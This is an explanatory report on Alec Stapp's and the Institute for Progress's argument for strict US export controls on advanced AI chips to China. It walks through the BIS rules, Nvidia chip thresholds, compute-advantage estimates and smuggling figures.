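# Alec Stapp's case for tight semiconductor export controls on China

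## Alec Stapp, the Institute for Progress and the rules of 2022 and 2023

Alec Stapp is the co-founder and chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy. He argues that the United States should keep its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The core of that policy is two sets of rules that the Commerce Department released in October 2022 and October 2023. The rules concern compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train AI models and to run the finished models, which is called inference.

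Stapp has written little about chips, mostly short posts on X. The detailed analysis comes from his colleagues at IFP, whose claims are not necessarily his.

### Stapp and IFP

Stapp has a master's degree in economics from George Mason University. Before 2022 he was director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute and a fellow at the International Center for Law and Economics, the Niskanen Center and the Mercatus Center, according to IFP. He founded IFP in 2022 with Caleb Watney, who had also worked at the Progressive Policy Institute and Mercatus. The two ran it as co-chief executives until Watney gave up that role in 2026.

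Chips are a small part of IFP's work. It names five policy areas: metascience (how governments and institutions fund and organise research), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology, which includes export controls. It picks issues that it judges to be important, open to change now, and worked on by few others. Its staff publish reports, brief congressional offices and give technical help to federal agencies.

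IFP's stated policy is to accept no donations from corporations or foreign governments. This excludes Nvidia, whose sales the controls reduce, as well as any company that might gain from the controls. IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters, and says most of its funding is unrestricted. Foundations can have views too, and Open Philanthropy has been a large funder of work on risks from AI.

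### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a product or technology may go to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

An exporter first checks the product against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions. If the product fits a description, the exporter looks up whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. If it does, the exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it has announced in advance, such as a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in 2023 that a presumption of denial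 still leaves room for approval case by case.

BIS can also control a sale because of who is buying or what the buyer will do with the goods. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. It covers only the organisations it names, and the Congressional Research Service points out that unlisted subsidiaries and affiliates have been able to keep buying. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or equipment. Without it, the chip controls would have an obvious gap, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan.

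Before 2018, American firms could sell China a wide range of chip technology. Exports of chipmaking tools to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. The first Trump administration tightened policy mostly by restricting sales to particular companies, especially Huawei. The October 2022 rule controlled exports of whole classes of technology to all of China.

### The October 2022 rule

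The stated purpose of the 2022 controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard for exporters to tell harmless customers from military ones, which is the reason for controlling sales to the whole country. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had described the aim more broadly the month before. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes him as wanting "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

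For chips, the rule set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that do different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rule included the data-exchange condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, which must constantly pass results to each other. Most applications to sell such chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

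The supercomputer control was based on how a chip would be used, so even a chip below the two thresholds could need a licence if the exporter knew it was going into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

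A third set of provisions dealt with China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added certain chipmaking tools to the control list and required licences for items going to any Chinese factory above a certain technical level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the levels: processor chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. BIS would presumptively deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for foreign-owned ones case by case. The rule also covered items that would help China build its own chipmaking tools.

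Finally, BIS barred "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting the making of advanced chips at such factories without a licence. The rule therefore applied to an American engineer servicing a foreign-made machine in a Chinese plant, even if it did not cover the machine itself.

The provisions took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022, before the public had commented on them. Companies complained about the haste. BIS later replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

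### The October 2023 revision

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the military rationale and gave two practical reasons for changing the 2022 rule. BIS reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

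The revision dropped data-exchange speed as a test. In its place BIS defined two numbers:

- total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × bit length, summed over the chip's processing units;
- performance density = total processing performance ÷ the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres.

The factor of 2 appears because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the first number is in practice the same measure as in 2022. BIS added the second number to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one, since a small chip with modern circuitry has a low total but a high density.

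These numbers sort chips for data centres into two controlled tiers. The upper tier covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and any chip with at least 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. Selling these to China requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. The lower tier covers chips with a density below 5.92 that either score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller may notify BIS of a sale in this tier, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to let it proceed or require a licence. Chips for consumer products are exempt if they score below 4,800. The 1,600 threshold always comes with a density condition, although CSIS describes the change simply as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

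BIS expanded its licence requirements to counter diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country without a licence for them. Controlled chips now needed a licence for export to many more countries, and to anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't equip a data centre in, say, Malaysia with these chips without a licence. BIS did not restrict remote access, where a Chinese firm rents time on chips that someone else owns abroad, and only asked for comments on cloud services.

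The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the rest of the package. A companion rule controlled more types of chipmaking tools and clarified what US persons could do, and BIS put 13 Chinese organisations involved in advanced chip design on the Entity List. BIS also gave foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, new warning signs to look for. One was an order from a Chinese customer for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need and few firms can make.

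### Three Nvidia chips under the two tests

When the first rule appeared, Nvidia was selling an AI chip called the A100. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is over 4,800. Its links carried 600 gigabytes per second. The chip met both conditions, so it needed a licence.

Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, reported that the initial restrictions put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales that the company had expected from China. Nvidia responded by reducing the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the chip in China as the A800. Its processing score was still 4,992, but the 2022 rule covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia could legally export the A800 without a licence.

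The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so the A800's processing performance score of 4,992 was enough to put it in the upper tier. The chip also qualified on density, because its silicon measures 826 square millimetres and 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials credited the new density threshold with catching the A800 and its successor, the H800, though removing the link-speed test would have been enough to catch the A800.

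Nvidia then designed the H20, which it announced in November 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368. It has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 2.9. The score is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the first branch of the lower tier begins, and the density is below the 3.2 that the second branch requires. The 2022 rule would not have restricted the H20 either. Its links are faster than the A100's, but its processing score is less than half the rule's threshold of 4,800.

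| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | 2022 chip test | 2023 chip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was still subject to some controls. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from April 2025, places it in the lower-level categories of the control list, where a sale can need a licence if the chip is going into a supercomputer. IFP also observes that neither total processing performance nor performance density measures how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which the H20 does well and inference depends on. That omission became the subject of a dispute in 2025.

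### What Stapp said at the time

No known post, interview or newsletter records what Stapp thought of either rule when it appeared. On 7 October 2022, the day BIS released the first rule, IFP published a piece of his on climate policy. On 17 October 2023, the day of the second, it published his response to the White House science office about research on dangerous pathogens. None of the dozen pieces IFP lists under his name from January 2022 to November 2024 is about chip exports. The evidence that he supports tight controls therefore comes from later statements. IFP also gave its own assessment later, in *The H20 Problem*, where it judged that "the rationale behind export controls remains sound" and blamed their failures on slow updating and weak enforcement.

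### Main policy changes, 2024 to November 2026

The entries up to September 2025 draw mainly on the Congressional Research Service.

- **October 2024:** BIS opens its validated end-user programme, which spares approved sites from separate licences, to data centres around the world.
- **December 2024:** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List.
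- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out new checks for foundries and chip-packaging firms.
- **April 2025:** The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 in China.
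- **May 2025:** BIS announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and warns that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US controls.
- **July 2025:** BIS lifts recent licence requirements on chip-design software after China agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, on terms that give the government 15% of the proceeds.
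- **September 2025:** BIS adds 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and withdraws standing authorisations for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200, a full chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* recounts.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens a licensing path for the H200, under a volume limit that IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts at about 900,000 chips.
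- **April 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances a range of export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).
- **November 2026:** BIS issues a further export control rule.

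## The argument that computing power is America's main advantage

### The H200 decision and Stapp's post

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips American firms were then buying. Sales would go only to "approved customers", as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. The government would take a 25% cut, and the sales would have to meet national security conditions that Trump did not specify. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and promised the same approach for AMD and Intel.

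Stapp wrote on X that it was a "massive own goal to export these AI chips to China," in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. Stapp added that the H200 was six times more powerful than the H20, until then the most powerful chip approved for export. He opposed the sale because "our compute advantage is the main thing keeping us ahead of China in AI."

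In the post, Stapp compares two chips and says where the American lead comes from, but he doesn't argue for either claim. His colleagues at IFP had made the case the day before Trump's announcement, in a long paper on Hopper chips.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) describes the terms. BIS reviews applications case by case and caps sales of each product to China at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users.

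Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing was partly responsible. CSIS's *Export Controls* says that Chinese customs officials refused the chips entry in January, and that the government later let a handful of firms import some.

### Is the H200 six times as powerful as the H20?

The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion. The H200 is therefore 6.7 times as powerful, with a total processing performance of 15,832 compared with the H20's 2,368. The Wire China gives the same ratio for the H100, an older Hopper chip with the same processing speed as the H200.

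IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as "almost 6x", but the two speeds listed in its appendix give a ratio of 6.7. The difference may come from a mix-up between "times as powerful" and "times more powerful", since a chip that is 6.7 times as powerful as another is 5.7 times more powerful. Stapp's six is a fair round number either way.

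Nvidia also lists a higher speed for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations a second, which the chip reaches only when a model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets it skip part of the work. Dividing that by the H20's ordinary speed of 296 trillion gives a ratio of 13.4. But the H20 can skip zeros too, and comparing the chips on the same basis brings the ratio back to 6.7.

All of these figures measure arithmetic speed, which usually limits training. Inference depends more on memory speed, where the gap is small. The H200's memory transfers about 4.8 terabytes a second and the H20's about 4. Stapp's comparison is sound for training but overstates the difference for much of inference.

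### The argument as premises

IFP's papers do not set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Progress in AI depends on compute.
2. China cannot make enough AI chips to meet its own demand.
3. Chips that the United States sells to China therefore add to China's total and narrow the American lead.

The case for the first premise is that AI companies need chips at every stage, to test ideas, train models and serve customers. According to a December analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research and only the rest on training and running its public models. The analysis also argues that the advantage compounds, because better products bring in revenue that pays for more chips. IFP reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

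Some of the best evidence comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that bans on advanced chips were his firm's problem. Sam Winter-Levy likewise reported, in a January interview for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that DeepSeek's chief executive had called access to computing power its primary obstacle. A company that wants more chips has every reason to complain, but DeepSeek made a similar admission in its technical paper on the V3.2 model. By Mowshowitz's account, the paper makes clear that more compute could have produced a much more capable model.

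This shows that compute limits what a good laboratory can do. Stapp goes further and calls compute the *main* thing keeping the United States ahead. IFP reaches this conclusion largely by elimination. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) concede that China trains more PhDs in science and engineering, generates several times as much electricity and has the same access to public internet data, and that DeepSeek has matched American companies in efficiency. That leaves chips as the obvious American strength, though they do not compare chips with capital or the ability to attract foreign researchers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who also favours controls, was slightly more cautious in June 2026, calling compute "likely" to be the decisive factor.

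### What China can make

Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist wrote both the Blackwell paper and the Hopper paper. They compare output in "B300-equivalents", named after Nvidia's best Blackwell chip at the time. A chip with half the B300's total processing performance counts as half a B300. They forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1–2% of American output. Chips count as American if American companies design them, though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them.

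The two ends of the Huawei range come from forecasters who disagreed about whether output would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected output to fall from 146,000 in 2025 to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

Adamson and colleagues identify two bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips: processor manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory. China has far fewer production lines for advanced processors, and only 5–20% of the Huawei AI chips made on them work, against perhaps 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. From these differences, they estimate that the United States and its partners had 170 to 180 times China's effective processor capacity in 2025. They also calculate that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. Bloomberg's forecast of 160,000 B300-equivalents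 would therefore require a good deal of stockpiled or foreign memory. Huawei did stockpile Korean memory in 2024, so that forecast isn't impossible.

All these estimates assume that the United States and its allies will keep and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools. They are also based mostly on models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from Korea, so by October 2025 nobody had shown that China could make such chips in volume on its own.

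IFP concludes from this shortage that American chips would add to China's supply rather than displace Chinese chips. Huawei could sell everything it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market, and Beijing could reserve some customers for domestic chips, as it already did in critical infrastructure. Whether sales would keep China dependent on American technology is a separate dispute.

### Why IFP counts total compute

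IFP argues that selling only weaker chips would not protect a country's lead, because buyers can make up the difference by connecting more of them. The proposed B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip, would have had half the B300's performance at about half its price. To match a B300 training cluster, a Chinese company using B30As would spend twice as much on networking and about 10% more on servers, but 20% less on energy. Overall, the B30A cluster would cost 1.24 times as much as the B300 cluster.

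The same method gives a premium of about 50% for the H200. A standard eight-chip B300 server does 36 thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 server does 16 thousand trillion, so the buyer needs 2.25 times as many H200 servers to get the same computing power, but each is cheaper. IFP expects the Chinese government would pay part of the extra cost.

Nvidia advertised a much wider gap, with Blackwell 30 times better than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues divide this by 2 because AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because the H200 might work in larger networks than Nvidia now supports, and by 2.5 because the H200 costs less. This leaves Blackwell only 1.7 times better. The networking adjustment is the doubtful one because it depends on Chinese engineers reviving a configuration that Nvidia no longer seems to sell. If they could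 not, Khan and colleagues accept that running a typical large model on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much.

### From 31x to less than 4x: the B30A

The compute advantage in IFP's papers is the ratio of AI computing power that the United States would obtain to what China would obtain, counting only chips produced in 2026. For the B30A the authors assumed that American users would get 75% of the American chips not sold to China, with partner countries taking the rest. They estimated China's own output by averaging the two Huawei forecasts and adding 50% for other Chinese companies, which gives 167,000 B300-equivalents. With no exports and no smuggling, the calculation is:

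0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

The paper then varies how many chips reach China and whether manufacturers can make extra chips to replace them. China's totals in the table follow from the paper's inputs.

| Scenario for 2026 | China's total (B300-equivalents) | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31x | 31x |
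| No exports, China smuggles 4% of planned US output | 443,000 | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.3 million | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.1 million | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| China buys 45% of the whole US industry's planned output | 3.3 million | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% reflects a rush to stockpile, like the one in 2024, when Chinese buyers provided well over 40% of some toolmakers' revenue. For the last scenario, the text gives 31% as the share of planned output when supply can grow, but only 45% produces the paper's result of 1.6x.

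Even a little smuggling would change the ratio greatly because China's own output is so small. Smuggling 4% of American production would more than double China's supply and cut the advantage by almost two-thirds. The 31x figure therefore applies only if enforcement is perfect. If 4% leaks out anyway, the more realistic comparison is between about 12x without legal sales and 4x or less with them, so legal sales would still greatly reduce the advantage.

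The 31x figure also does not describe the chips that the two countries already own, for which estimates of the US lead are smaller. Adamson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the United States has five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one before adjusting for quality. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the compute ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The lowest estimate, from ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), gives the United States 44% of global computing capacity and China about a quarter. These estimates differ in what they count, but all put the United States ahead. If new chips arrived at 31 to 1, or even 12 to 1, most of these gaps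 would widen over time.

### From 21–49x to 1.2–6.7x: the H200

For the H200, Khan and colleagues replaced the single figure of 31x with a range. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper and Huawei chips cannot go below 8 bits. The B300, a Blackwell chip, runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. Total processing performance puts both kinds of arithmetic on one scale, which can mislead when only one of the chips being compared has a 4-bit mode, so the paper gives separate results for 8-bit and 4-bit use.

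| Arithmetic that US companies use | No exports, no smuggling | Unlimited H200 exports |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 21x | 4.0x to 1.3x |
| 4-bit where the chips allow it | 49x | 6.7x to 2.1x |

IFP assumes that about 70% of American compute could benefit from the 4-bit mode. Tripling that 70% and leaving the rest unchanged multiplies the American total by 2.4, which accounts for the increase from 21x to 49x. In late 2025 companies were only beginning to use 4-bit numbers, and the industry experts IFP consulted knew of none that was getting the full speed benefit in training, so the 8-bit row was the better guide at that time.

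Chinese demand affects America's advantage more than number format does. Going from the lowest to the highest demand cuts the advantage to about a third, while switching formats changes it by a factor of about 1.6. The authors assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much computing power for its money at 8 bits, with state subsidies of no more than $15 billion. They also assumed that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue, because the H200 would not fully replace them.

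The low end of the range is slightly uncertain because it is 1.2x in the paper's summary and 1.3x in the body. The current web version still contains both figures. It also ties the range of 4.0x to 1.3x to 4-bit use, although the paper's method implies 8-bit.

These results assume unlimited sales, which the January rule does not allow. IFP estimates in a 2026 paper that the cap permits at most about one million chips, mostly H200s. By total processing performance, a million H200s equal about 264,000 B300-equivalents. Adding them to the 167,000 in the B30A calculation would reduce the advantage from 31x to about 12x, assuming no smuggling. IFP also says that a million chips would be about four times what China could make in 2026, but that ratio holds only under the lowest forecast of Huawei's output, and it falls to 1.6 if the 167,000 figure is used instead.

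CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026, so how far the American lead would shrink depends largely on the cap and on Beijing's own restrictions.

### Whether chips for China mean fewer for Americans

Exports could also reduce the American side of the ratio. IFP's 2026 paper estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300. Both chips use the same type of memory stack, with six in an H200 and eight in a B200, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

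A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200, so the delayed B200s would have supplied 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP calls its estimate a maximum because it assumes the supply of this memory is completely fixed.

That assumption is close to true for 2026. All three large suppliers had already sold their full production for the year. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customer demand for memory, and neither Micron nor SK Hynix expected its new factories to reach mass production before 2027. Samsung planned to raise its capacity by nearly half, but mainly for the next generation of memory. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also wrote in May that adding capacity would take years.

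The conclusion that the United States loses more computing power than China gains depends on how much of the memory comes out of American orders. The loss is larger only if more than 59% of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s. If extra production supplied half of the memory, only 37,500 B200s would be delayed, and the lost computing power would be about 85% of China's gain. IFP also estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute. If American users would have received that share of the delayed B200s, their loss would be 1.3 times China's gain instead of 1.7.

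Memory would also have to be the constraint on B200 production. A B200 also needs advanced processors and packaging, and IFP reports shortages of both. If packaging were the tightest constraint, freeing memory would yield fewer than 75,000 extra chips. In March 2026, Nvidia moved factory capacity from H200s to Rubin chips while it waited for Chinese import approvals. This is good evidence that the products compete for production, but it doesn't confirm the six-for-eight exchange because Rubin uses a different type of memory.

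None of this applies to chips that Nvidia has already made. IFP estimates that by March 2026 the company had up to 950,000 H200s in stock, including about 250,000 produced that year, enough for most or all of the exports the rule allows. American demand for new H200s had collapsed. Recorded sales of Hopper chips other than the H20 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP thought there was only weak public evidence that selling existing stock would deprive American customers. It said some might still buy at the $27,000 per chip reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, and proposed that BIS ask sellers for their private order and price data before granting licences.

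## The gaps that Stapp and IFP want closed

Stapp's post about the H200 opposed a single sale. The proposals for closing gaps in the rules come from his colleagues at IFP, members of Congress and BIS. The gaps concern chips designed to stay below the limits, chips that reach China without a licence, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the machines and parts that China needs to make its own. By December 2026 BIS had issued a rule on some of these gaps, and congressional leaders had agreed to include three related bills in the annual defence bill.

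### Chips under the limits: the H20

The H20 stayed under the 2023 thresholds because BIS measured arithmetic speed and left out memory speed. IFP argued in its April 2025 paper that this omission had become serious because developers now relied on inference to build models as well as to run them. They used it to produce synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also used far more computation for each answer.

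During inference, a chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory as it produces text, so fast memory can make up for slow arithmetic. IFP said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although the rules banned the H100 and allowed the H20. The H100 is still much faster for training, so IFP's case depends on how much of a developer's work is inference, a share IFP expected to keep growing.

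The immediate problem was an order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. IFP argued that BIS could stop the sale without a new rule, because the supercomputer control already applied to the H20. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place are enough to count as a supercomputer, so the three buyers would have needed almost 500 separate data centres to stay within the law.

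IFP also thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already, since training its Hunyuan-Large model on a smaller cluster would have taken at least four months. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic about the order, because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took and IFP says only that the company may have used H20s.

The paper made five recommendations:

1. BIS should stop the shipments by sending Nvidia a letter saying that they would probably break the supercomputer control.
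2. Nvidia should investigate whether its Chinese customers had already broken it.
3. BIS should write a new rule for inference chips.
4. The White House should set up a technical team, ideally in the government's AI Safety Institute, to warn officials early about changes of this kind.
5. BIS should track chips after export.

IFP offered two ways to close the third gap. BIS already controlled high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, so it could extend that control to any data-centre chip packaged with such memory, which would be simple because the definitions already existed. Alternatively, BIS could add memory speed to its thresholds, which would be easier to adjust later.

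The first recommendation was out of date shortly after IFP published the paper, when Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports, by IFP's account on the same supercomputer grounds. The timing does not show that IFP influenced the decision, because the paper cites reports that new H20 rules might already be ready.

The restriction lasted about three months. The US government lifted it in July 2025 and BIS approved sales the next month, but Beijing then limited imports of the chip. By then, Chinese firms had bought almost $18 billion of H20s. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts these as equal to about 220,000 H100s. The conversion is based on arithmetic speed, so it understates how useful the chips are for inference.

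*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Both provisions cover chips that already need a licence, whereas IFP's third recommendation would extend licensing to more chips.

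### Diversion

The 2023 rule covered foreign buyers with a Chinese parent, but a company in Singapore or Malaysia without one could in practice buy the same chips freely. Passing them on to China was illegal, but BIS had no license application to review beforehand. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have closed this gap.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips that matches one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

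Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each was likely to sell, then added an amount for buyers who do not use dealers.

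| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips diverted abroad | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its main text allows for anything from 10% to 80%. (A note in the same study puts the upper end at 60%.)

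Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. In the larger one, prosecutors have accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but alleges that most of the equipment went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the company has denied wrongdoing, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

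Other researchers' estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (with a range of 20,000 to 800,000), and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch borrowed from CNAS for its estimate of the Chinese market.

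Even so, the amounts are large compared with China's own production. Epoch's median is about 174,000 B300-equivalents, the unit IFP uses, slightly more than the 167,000 IFP expected Chinese companies to produce in 2026. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

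### Checking where chips are

IFP wants BIS to reward companies that build location checks into their chips. In the method it favours, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of that computer. IFP says the method can show which country a chip is in, is hard to fool and needs no extra hardware. Chips without the feature would face stricter controls in countries where BIS suspects smuggling. BIS had already made location checks a condition of one programme for approved data centres.

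The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" of the department's choice on covered chips sent abroad. Regular audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the law might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text does not require the audits to be unannounced and that the deadline is too long.

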